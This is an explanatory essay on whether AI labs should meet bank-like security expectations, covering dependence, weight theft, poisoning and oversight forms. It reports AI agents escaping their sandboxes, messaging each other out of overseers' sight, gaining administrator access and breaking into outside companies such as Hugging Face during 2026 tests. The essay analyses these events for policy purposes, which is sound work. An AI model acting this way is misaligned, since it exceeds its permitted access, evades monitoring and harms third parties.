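# Should AI labs be held to the security expectations of banks, cloud providers and critical infrastructure operators?

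## What the question asks

The question is whether AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should meet security expectations similar to those for banks, cloud providers and critical infrastructure operators. All three answer to outsiders for their security. Regulators inspect banks. Business customers expect cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, to produce certificates and audit reports. Governments class systems such as power grids and water systems as critical infrastructure because their loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy or public health, and the law often sets security duties for the firms that run them. The reason for these expectations is much the same in each case. A security failure harms many people who had no say in the firm's defences.

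There are two main arguments for holding AI labs to these security expectations. The reliance argument is that labs owe strong security because others depend on their services. The hazard argument is that they owe it because what they hold could harm outsiders if it escaped or if somebody stole or altered it. A lab with no customers would owe nothing under the reliance argument but might still owe a great deal under the hazard argument.

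The question became pressing in 2026. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) attacked governments, banks and private companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now arise while a lab is still developing a model. By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation, and Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three accept independent testing. The US federal government, though, still relies mostly on voluntary safeguards. Several states have passed laws, but proposals for mandatory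 federal rules had not become law by late November, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### What a lab is and what it holds

Any rule for AI labs needs a definition of which companies count as labs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any company that trains, or significantly extends, general-purpose models that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They prefer this to a threshold of computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk. A bank that runs its help desk on another company's model is not a lab under this definition. A company that stopped improving its models would eventually no longer count as a lab, as the best models improved.

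A lab's central asset is its model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given suitable computers. A lab also holds its code and methods for training models, and the data that customers send it, which may include private documents or a company's source code. It may also hold unreleased models, which it can use for its own research long before the public sees them, or never release at all. An outsider who tests only the public products can therefore miss the lab's most capable system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) adds the computing infrastructure and the functions that a model performs for others.

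Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes secrecy pointless for those models. Brundage and colleagues accept that only part of their scheme suits such "open-weight" models. The comparison with banks is strongest for labs that keep their weights closed.

Software developers now generate much of their code with language models, and US federal agencies have adopted AI rapidly, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes banks using AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Some of these users already face the kind of outside demands that labs might one day face.

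### What security protects

Information security has a fairly settled meaning that is not specific to banks or AI. A US federal statute, published on GovInfo, defines it as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction in order to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. The glossary entry *information security*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the same threats and properties.

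Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. A bank loses it when a stranger reads customers' account records, and a lab loses it when a thief copies a model's weights. The lab's loss is much harder to remedy, because a bank can cancel a stolen card and issue another, but a lab cannot recall a copied model.

Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy the information. In banking, an insider's breach of integrity caused the British bank Barings to collapse in 1995. Nick Leeson ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades, which let him conceal losses of about £827 million, as Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) recounts. At a lab, an insider or intruder might carry out what Lin and colleagues call poisoning, which means adding doctored examples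 to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in ways that suit the attacker.

Availability means timely and reliable access. A bank loses availability when card payments stop going through, and a lab loses it when its servers stop responding. Every product that calls the lab's models then stops working too.

The two arguments for strong security depend on different properties. The reliance argument is mostly about availability and integrity, because customers need the service to run and its answers to be sound, though they also want their own data kept private. The hazard argument is about keeping the weights confidential and preventing tampering. A lab could therefore have excellent uptime and still fail badly at keeping its weights confidential, the property that matters most to people who have never used its products.

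### Security and safety

Security is protection against intruders, insiders and tampering, while safety is about how the model behaves. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is safe but insecure because it drives well in ordinary traffic but can be hacked remotely. In the other, a medical AI system keeps its data secure but is unsafe because it gives biased results.

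A precaution that works against accidents may do nothing against an adversary. Suppose Alice sends Bob some text with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise on the line has garbled the text, his number will almost certainly differ from hers. But if an adversary, Eve, changes the text on purpose, she can calculate a new checksum for her version, and Bob's check will pass. To stop this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. Similarly, a lab that has thoroughly tested its model's behaviour has not shown that it can protect the weights from theft.

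Usage varies. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. Lin and colleagues' own definitions describe a property of an AI system, but bank regulators look at a whole organisation, including its staff, suppliers and premises, so the organisation is the more useful unit for the comparison with banks. Labs treat safety and security as separate but related jobs. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that the company had delayed training its next model "to improve its security and alignment", in a post that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what its makers intend, which is part of safety.

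The distinction between safety and security is harder to draw when the model is the intruder. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during an internal test of their hacking abilities, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems, although nobody had told them to target it. The other company suffered an ordinary security breach. For OpenAI, it was both a safety failure, because the models did something nobody intended, and a security failure, because the isolation controls did not hold. Lin and colleagues' definition lists hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders as adversaries, but not the lab's own models.

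Defences against such a model are still mostly security tools: separate networks, tight permissions, and monitoring by people who can cut the connection. So it makes sense to count containment as part of a lab's security, even though the fault may lie in how the model behaves. Bank rules offer less of a precedent for containment, because a bank's vault only has to keep thieves out.

### Four things "resemble" can mean

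People who want a lab's security to resemble a bank's may want quite different things.

People who ask this question may want labs to have the same strength of protection, so that a lab is about as hard to rob as a bank. Strength can only be judged relative to an attacker. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker the defences should stop, on a scale that rises from SL1 to SL5.

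Or they may want labs to adopt the same specific measures. Observer's article, an opinion piece, argues for this with AI agents. After Barings, it seems obvious that a trader should not keep the only record of his own trades, and the piece proposes that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did. That seems sensible to borrow. But copying a bank's measures does not guarantee that a lab will be as secure as a bank, let alone as secure as a lab needs to be. If a bank wrote its security manual mainly to stop fraudsters, a lab could follow all of it and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. A hard limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights might protect the lab better, though few banks would want one.

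A third possibility is the same kind of outside oversight, in which an independent party has the right to inspect a lab and perhaps the power to order changes. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that Amodei has suggested policymakers could draw on bank supervision when writing rules for independent evaluators inside labs.

Finally, they may mean the same accountability after failure, through fines, damages, or the loss of permission to operate. Labs can be held accountable this way without any specific security rule. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over attacks by its agents, while state officials were still discussing what security standards to set. This accountability can also apply alongside rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes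 legislation with mandatory testing and auditing. He adds, in a passage that Zvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

Others have divided the subject in similar ways. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, separates an agreed account of what counts as secure enough, reasons for companies to comply, and grounds for outsiders to believe that they do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that circulated in November, divides the subject into standards, oversight and accountability. A September letter to the US Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asks for binding government standards and, separately, mandatory independent audits. All three use "standards" to cover both how strong security should be and which measures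 a company should take. This is harmless for most purposes but a problem here, because a lab may need stronger security than a bank and rather different measures to achieve it.

A lab could be as well defended as any bank without being answerable to outsiders for its security. For example, it might keep its weights on isolated machines that only a handful of staff can reach, and pay skilled hackers to attack it, who fail. If no outsider has the right to inspect the lab, its customers and the government have only its word that it is secure. If a rival pulls ahead and the managers loosen the controls, nobody outside will know.

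The second lab has an on-site inspector with access to everything. She reports that several hundred employees can copy the weights. The managers agree with her report but postpone the fixes until after the next release. This lab is supervised like a bank but has little of the protection a bank has.

Something like the second case happened at Barings. An internal audit flagged the weaknesses in Singapore the year before the bank collapsed, and management did not act on it promptly. The parallel is imperfect because those auditors worked for the bank, and an outside authority might have forced management to fix them. Barings does show, though, that a correct finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. The first lab, by contrast, is protected, but only for as long as its managers want to be.

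### Minimum rules, supervision, certification and audit

Outside oversight comes in several forms, and public debate often runs them together. Four of them matter most for labs.

- Minimum rules are security measures that the law obliges every covered firm to have. They apply whether or not the firm thinks them worthwhile, and a regulator or court can penalise a firm that lacks them.
- Supervision is continuing oversight by an authority that can inspect a firm and order changes. Because the supervisor judges the particular firm, it can object to a weakness that no rule mentions.
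- Certification is a statement by an accredited or authorised body that defined systems met a published standard. It covers those systems as they stood at the time of the check, and nothing else that the firm runs.
- An audit is an independent check of a firm's practices or claims against stated criteria. The auditor reports what it finds, and usually has no power to make the firm fix it.

Supervision can change without new rules. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. Mayer Brown, a law firm, stresses that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations. The framework guides examiners in applying existing expectations, and much of its language concerns what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

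A certificate does not establish whether a product suits the buyer. Two US bank oversight bodies have backed a new council that plans voluntary standards for banks' technology suppliers, with one shared assessment of each supplier replacing many separate reviews. National Law Review's *FDIC and CSBS Back Voluntary Standards for Bank Service Providers* (2026) cautions that a bank using the assessment must still review whether the supplier and the contract fit its own risks.

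Brundage and colleagues propose audits that include both verification, which establishes whether a claim is true, and evaluation, which measures what a system or company is actually like. They insist that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. Without such standards, a lab that claims only to encrypt its weights can pass a check of that claim while hundreds of employees hold the key. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits of AI developers from 2028, according to Tam, and their value for security will depend on what the auditors have to check.

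## Whether others depend on AI labs as they depend on banks and cloud providers

All of these forms of oversight put burdens on a lab, so outsiders need some reason for imposing them. The reliance argument offers one. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Essential services use the models of a few labs.
2. They cannot quickly switch to another supplier when a lab fails.
3. The harm from a failure reaches people who have no contract with the lab.
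4. Contracts, reputation and legal liability do not make the lab pay for that harm.
5. When a company's failures cost outsiders a lot and nothing makes it pay, a public authority may set its security.

The premises support the conclusion only when taken together. If a hospital can replace a lab's model within the hour, the lab's failure is only a nuisance. If nobody can switch but the lab pays for all the damage, the lab already has enough reason to prevent a failure. The weakest premise at present is that customers cannot switch quickly.

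### How far essential services use labs' models

Finance has unusually detailed figures because its regulators ask for them. The latest come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Comparisons with 2024 are rough because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey and describe only those firms, not the whole sector.

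*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm, the suppliers' share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

Firms depend on outside suppliers less than the 53% suggests. They rated only about 7% of their systems as high-materiality, so fewer than 4 in every 100 reported systems were both bought in and highly material. In 2024, the figure was between 5 and 6 in every 100. It fell because firms now report a great many minor systems. But the number of high-materiality systems rose, and so did suppliers' share of them, so the current respondents have a larger number of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers than respondents had two years ago.

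"Third-party AI" is also a much wider category than AI labs. It would include a specialist software company's fraud detector, which may not contain any lab's model. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, so a large minority were other kinds of AI. The category can also hide reliance on labs. A bank may build a system itself but have it call a lab's model, or buy software from a supplier that rents its model from a lab. Reliance on labs could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

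A better measure of concentration is the share of the biggest model suppliers. Many firms reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the supplier's computers. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest suppliers of models by API accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) puts the share of the three largest model providers at 44%. That is fairly concentrated, but a count of relationships does not show how much work passes through each, and some of the suppliers may be cloud companies reselling a lab's model.

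Firms can also use AI heavily without depending on it. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but mostly to recommend decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. If a model that recommends decisions stops responding, staff can still make the decisions, but more slowly. This fallback lasts only as long as the firm keeps enough people who remember how to do the work.

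For now, then, British finance uses labs' models widely but could do most of its essential work without them. The respondents expect their exposure to grow, though. Wraight reports that 40% rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, every Anthropic customer lost access to the lab's newest models within hours of a US government order. Anthropic received the order, issued under export control law, on 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. It later explained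 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, after 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

No one has reported much disruption, and Anthropic's other models kept running. According to Claude Marketplaces, an unofficial digest of Anthropic news, programs that called Fable 5 by name received errors, while new sessions fell back to a weaker model, either the user's default or Claude Opus 4.8. Developers had to edit the programs that failed, but other users could keep working.

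Customers who wanted to leave Anthropic had an alternative. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. It is much less clear how many customers left, or how fast. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* claims that MiniMax M3, a rival model, had been the third most popular among Kilo's users on the model marketplace OpenRouter since the news broke. But Kilo sells access to such models, and without an earlier ranking for comparison, its claim does not show that anyone switched. No independent count seems to exist.

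The suspension was in any case a weak test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone builds an essential service that quickly. A better test would be a bank losing all of a lab's models after running its agents on them for a year. Something closer happened in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using any of Anthropic's products, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. If the department or its contractors published how long the change took them, that would be much better evidence than the Fable 5 suspension.

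Still, customers can learn from the episode that a supplier can fail without notice and without a breach. Buying Fable 5 through several clouds would not have helped, because Anthropic withdrew the model itself, so customers would have needed a different model.

The model was also different when it came back. Anthropic had added guardrails that diverted some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse answers on biology and coding. A bank that had tested its systems against the June version would have had to test them again. Customers face this problem even without a suspension. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the group, chaired by officials from the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice.

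### Whether customers can switch

For simple jobs, customers can avoid depending on any one lab by using several. A firm that uses a model to summarise documents can switch to another lab's model, check a sample of the results and carry on.

Agents are harder to move to a new model. A firm that builds an agent writes instructions that suit one model, connects it to internal systems, sets its permissions and tests the result, and it must redo much of this if it changes models. In the Bank of England's (2026) summary of roundtables with firms, some participants expected switching to become harder as models become embedded in agents throughout a firm's core processes. An expert panel at the Bank also doubts that customers' ability to replace AI suppliers will keep pace with adoption, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*. Both are forecasts, but Lewis Silkin also reports that only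 a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested their exit plans, and without a test a firm does not know how long leaving a supplier would take.

A contract with a second lab protects a bank well if only that bank has to switch. But if a large lab fails, all its customers will turn to the remaining labs at once, and those labs will need enough spare computing power to serve them. AI Consortium members also worried that firms might struggle to respond when a widely used AI service fails, because so few companies supply computing capacity.

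Another reply is that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months. If so, a bank that falls back on an open-weight model gets roughly what the best lab was selling a few months earlier, which was presumably good enough for the bank then. No lab can withdraw the copy, and the bank can run it on its own machines or choose among hosts. Kilo, for example, lists three companies offering MiniMax M3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released an open-weight coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on the same day that Fable 5 became unavailable.

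This objection is strong for ordinary office work but weaker for defence against hackers, because a defender may need a model as good as the attacker's. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to selected government and technology partners so that they could find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure. A substitute from several months earlier might miss some of those flaws. A bank that has downloaded a fallback model also can't start using it the same day unless it already has machines to run it on and approval from its own risk department.

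A third reply is that the real concentration is in cloud services and chips. The survey supports this for cloud services, where the three largest suppliers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of reported relationships, compared with 54% for the three largest model suppliers. Firms also described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to warn financial firms against relying on a single supplier of critical software. The UK Treasury chose Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties for financial regulators to oversee. None of the four is mainly an AI lab, although Google's parent company also owns Google DeepMind.

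So clouds probably deserve attention first. But a bank that gets its models through a cloud depends on the lab as well as the cloud. If it uses two labs through one cloud, it loses access to both when the cloud goes down. Adding a second cloud doesn't help a bank with only one lab if that lab withdraws its models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. To be safe from both kinds of failure, a bank needs two labs and two clouds.

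Chips are a different kind of bottleneck, because those already in data centres would keep working if the leading chipmaker stopped shipping tomorrow. No bank's software would stop that day, but labs and cloud providers would struggle to expand or to take on a failed rival's customers.

### A bank run and a model outage

A model outage works differently from a bank run. People who compare labs with banks sometimes have a run in mind because it is the classic case of one firm's failure hurting everyone.

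Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million. It keeps £10 million in cash and has lent out the other £90 million. The loans are sound, but the bank could get only £60 million for them if it had to sell them this week. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank can pay out only £70 million, and those at the back of the queue get nothing. So a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, even if she believes the loans are sound. A bank can therefore fail just because its depositors fear it will, and that fear can spread to depositors at similar banks.

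A lab's customers have no reason to leave just because others are leaving. If half of them leave, the other half may well get faster service. Customers can also go back to work when an outage ends, although they have lost the hours in between. Governments insure deposits and central banks lend to banks in an emergency largely because of runs, so a lab's customers don't need either protection.

Trouble can still spread from one lab to others, but through overload. Rivals slow down or fail as the first lab's customers pour in.

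Shared mistakes can do more damage than shared downtime. Suppose forty lenders use the same model to read loan applications, and an update makes it misread a common type of payslip. All forty start rejecting the same people on the same day. Normally, a borrower wrongly rejected by one lender can try another, but here the others make the same mistake. The AI Consortium's members described this sort of dependence as a potential source of correlated risk, meaning that many firms go wrong together.

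A lab's bankruptcy, which might end its service permanently, would be the closest equivalent to a bank failure. Milliken and Seers report that the large cloud companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, and that the Bank of England thinks this borrowing makes financial stress more likely to spread. That is a reason to watch the AI industry's finances, but security rules would not reduce this risk.

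A model outage is therefore more like a day when card payments fail than like a bank run. The part of bank regulation that could carry over is operational resilience, the ability to keep essential services running or restore them quickly.

### Who suffers when a lab fails

A bank's customers have a contract with the bank but not with the lab whose model it uses, and they usually don't know which lab that is. People who depend on public services have even less choice. Börsen-Zeitung mentions an AI-assisted cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that interrupted benefit payments, and the claimants had no other department to turn to. The attack fits the hazard argument better, because it used AI and did not result from the failure of a lab the department relied on. But it does show how quickly a failure inside an organisation can reach people who had no part in its decisions.

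Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, said that when a supplier serves thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Wraight quotes him when discussing the cloud companies, but the reasoning would apply to any lab that became as widely used.

The main objection is that there is always a firm between the lab and the end customer, and that firm should handle the disruption when the lab fails. British rules leave regulated firms responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for a supplier's failure. If a bank has a second model ready, or enough staff to work without a model, its customers may never notice the lab's outage.

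This objection mostly holds for outages today, but it fails for confidentiality and integrity, the other two things that security protects. If a lab leaks documents that a bank has sent it, the bank cannot make its customers' secrets private again, however well it planned. If somebody has tampered with a model so that it answers normally except in a few chosen cases, the bank may keep using it for months, not knowing that it needs to switch to a second model. Outsiders therefore have more to fear from a lab's breaches than from its outages.

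### What a lab has reason to spend

A lab might protect outsiders without any rules because breaches hurt the lab too, but it may protect them too little if it considers only its own losses.

Suppose a serious breach would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A new security measure would cut the yearly probability of such a breach by one percentage point and cost the lab $40 million a year. The measure would reduce the lab's own expected losses by only $10 million a year, so the lab would lose money by adopting it, even though it would reduce total expected losses by $100 million a year.

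| | The lab alone | Everyone, including the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly value of a one-point cut in probability | $10 million | $100 million |
| Yearly value after paying $40 million | −$30 million | +$60 million |

A lab that considers only its own finances will reject the measure, leaving society worse off by an expected $60 million a year. The lab need not be careless or malicious to do this. It would also reject any other measure costing between $10 million and $100 million.

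These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. The measure breaks even for society if it cuts the probability of a breach by 0.4 percentage points. If it cut the probability by only 0.3 points, it would be worth $30 million to society, less than it costs, and a rule requiring it would waste money. Nobody can currently measure the probability of a breach at a lab that precisely, so claims about any particular measure should be modest. But even without precise estimates, as long as a lab bears only part of the harm, some measures will be worth buying for society and not for the lab.

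The lab would buy the $40 million measure if it expected to bear $4 billion of the total loss. For that to happen, contracts, reputation and liability would have to move $3 billion of the $9 billion onto the lab.

Contracts can shift some of a customer's losses to its AI supplier. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists liability, audit rights and incident handling among the terms firms now focus on when they buy AI. A large bank may get good terms, but software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay. The contract also covers losses to the bank's own customers only if the bank has to compensate them and can recover that money from the supplier.

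Reputation works best where customers can see what they are getting. Everyone can see an outage, but hardly anyone outside a lab can see whether it has separated its networks properly. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for systems they had bought. For highly material bought-in systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500. A lab that spends $40 million on security will find it hard to charge customers for protection they cannot see.

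Wraight reports that 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, more than named any other constraint. A lab that can convince banks it is secure therefore stands to win business. This suggests that reputation might give labs a much stronger incentive to improve security if outsiders could check their claims, and that credible audits might achieve part of what people want from binding rules.

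In practice, liability doesn't move the whole loss onto the lab, though in principle it could. An outsider has to find out that there was a breach and trace her loss to it. Courts in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to people who had no contract with the careless party. A lab also can't pay more than it has. California's suit against OpenAI may show how far liability extends when a lab's own agents attack people, but their situation differs from that of someone who missed a payment and dealt only with the lab's customer.

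A defender of the labs could answer that the lab's own loss would be far more than $1 billion. A lab that suffered a serious breach might lose customers, staff and investors, and perhaps its permission to sell. The US government took only an afternoon to get Fable 5 off the market over a suspected weakness in its safeguards. If a lab expected to lose $4 billion, it would buy the measure without being told to. That may be true of some labs and some breaches. If so, labs neglect fewer measures and rules are worth less than the example suggests.

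### What an authority could demand

Even if labs spend too little, an authority could regulate their customers instead of the labs, by telling every bank to keep a second model and practise switching to it. British regulators lean towards this approach. Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI, at least not yet, and Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, did not call for new regulation when he discussed the risks of AI agents in November.

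Regulating AI labs' customers makes sense for outages, because each bank knows which of its services must keep running and can arrange its own backup. It makes much less sense for leaks and tampering, because a bank cannot reorganise a lab's internal network. Each bank can send the lab a questionnaire, but they will all get much the same answers. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for companies that supply AI to the sector. A single competent review against those standards would probably cost less than hundreds of separate reviews and find more problems.

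An authority can also cause the failure it exists to prevent, as when a government order caused the Fable 5 outage. Anthropic, which was hardly a neutral party, complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. DeepLearning.AI also called for a predictable process. It disclosed in its article that "Andrew", presumably the company's founder Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers had found the weakness that led to the order. Whatever the merits of the order, a regulator that acts because people depend on a service has to weigh the harm of switching it off. The regulator might require labs to be able to exclude some users without cutting off the rest, which Anthropic could not do in June.

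The reliance argument also limits what an authority can ask of a lab, because it justifies security demands only in proportion to how much other people need the lab's service. By this argument, a lab whose models run hospital systems should face more demands than one that sells to hobbyists. The argument justifies no demands for an unreleased model, however capable, even though the lack of customers would not deter a thief.

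## What an AI lab has to guard

The hazard argument also covers unreleased models. Its first premise is that a lab holds models that could seriously harm outsiders if somebody stole them, altered them or let them loose. These outsiders have not agreed to the risk and can do little to reduce it, since they have no say over the lab's locks, staff or test machines and may not know that the models exist. The lab can reduce the risk much more cheaply than they can. But here too it would bear only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to spend enough. If all of that is true, a public authority may tell the lab how well to guard its models.

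Someone who stores dynamite at home owes the neighbours a good lock, even if he never sells any. Governments license explosives stores and nuclear plants for much the same reason. How much security an AI lab owes depends on what its models can do. A model that can hack into companies needs far more protection than one that can only write passable advertising copy.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran mainly on a research model that the company never intended to release, and the episode did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked. Under the reliance argument, nothing had gone wrong, even though Hugging Face had lost control of some of its servers.

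Sceptics can most easily challenge the claim that a lab's models add much to the dangers outsiders already face. If criminals can download an equally capable model for free, keeping the lab's model from them protects nobody. The claim needs checking separately for outages, for theft and tampering, and for models that attack outsiders on their own.

### Outages

Most of the harm an outage does to customers and the people they serve ends when the service returns, as with a failure of card payments. Some is permanent, for instance if a hospital delays an urgent scan. But an outage gives nobody a new means of hurting people, so it adds almost nothing to the hazard argument.

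### Stolen and altered weights

A bank that loses money to a thief can usually refund the customer and absorb the loss. Losing customers' records is worse, because the bank cannot get a copied record back and a customer cannot change her date of birth. Banks and cloud providers already guard some data that they could not recover once it was stolen.

Stolen records mainly harm the people they describe, but someone who steals a model's weights can use the model against anyone and run as many copies as he has computers for. He also escapes most of the lab's controls. Labs block much misuse with filters that check what customers send to a model and what it sends back, but the filters are separate from the weights, so a thief can run the model without them. The lab also can't cut off his access by closing his account, as it can with a customer. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does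 carry over with the weights, but the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing.

A thief would run a stolen model without these protections, and the labs' own tests give some idea of how much the protections do. After the July breach, OpenAI ran the same kind of hacking test and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked three breaches that its models carried out during tests. Both labs took these measurements after the breaches, when they knew what to look for, so the protections may do less against an unfamiliar attack.

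Secret tampering with a model is easier to reverse than theft but harder to discover. A lab with a clean backup can restore the model soon after discovering the tampering, but that does not undo decisions customers have already made using the altered version. A cloud provider would face a similar problem if an intruder altered a software update before release, because customers would trust the update and install it.

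By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading lab's weights, and the labs did not report one in their accounts of their 2026 incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that its models never copied themselves out. However, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

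This record is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who has copied a model has good reason to keep quiet and the lab may not have noticed. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations its models had broken into, neither had detected the intrusion.

### Whether rivals make theft harmless

If open-weight models catch up within months, a thief gains only those months. How much they matter depends on what defenders do with them.

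Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the lab lets defenders use it first. They fix 50 flaws a week. A thief who copies the weights after four weeks will find 800 flaws still open. If nobody steals the weights and an equally good open-weight model appears after 12 weeks, attackers will start with 400 flaws, or with none if it appears after 20 weeks. But if the open-weight model appears after four weeks, guarding the weights will have achieved nothing. If the defenders fix no flaws, guarding the weights will only have postponed the harm.

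These numbers are invented, but they show why a short lead can be worth protecting. Each new model also starts a new lead. The lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest, because they leave out models that the labs have not released. However, OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If so, guarding the weights of the attacking models will soon be much less valuable, though guarding their successors may not be.

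Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. One can therefore support guarding dangerous closed weights without opposing the publication of weights in general.

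A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Stronger protection for the weights does not prevent this, so a lab has to look for customers who send suspicious volumes of questions and cut them off. If it lets anyone copy most of a model's abilities this way, it gains little from spending another $40 million on guarding the weights. But the imitator has to pay for the training, can learn only what the answers reveal, and cannot question a model that the lab keeps to itself.

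Open models and imitation don't make tampering less harmful. They also don't help outsiders attacked by a model that the lab still holds, as happened several times in 2026.

### The breaches of 2026

Banks and cloud providers have no close equivalent to a model that attacks outsiders. Criminals launder money through banks and launch attacks from rented servers, but those criminals are customers. A better comparison is a security tester whom a bank hires to attack its own systems and who breaks into another company's.

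OpenAI was running its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were mostly supposed to have no internet access. The sandboxes could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages and was itself connected to the internet. From May, agents misused this service to leave one another messages and get online. In early July their activity crashed it. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents were online again. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, run their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security alarm, which concerned its own network, went off on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it publicly, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

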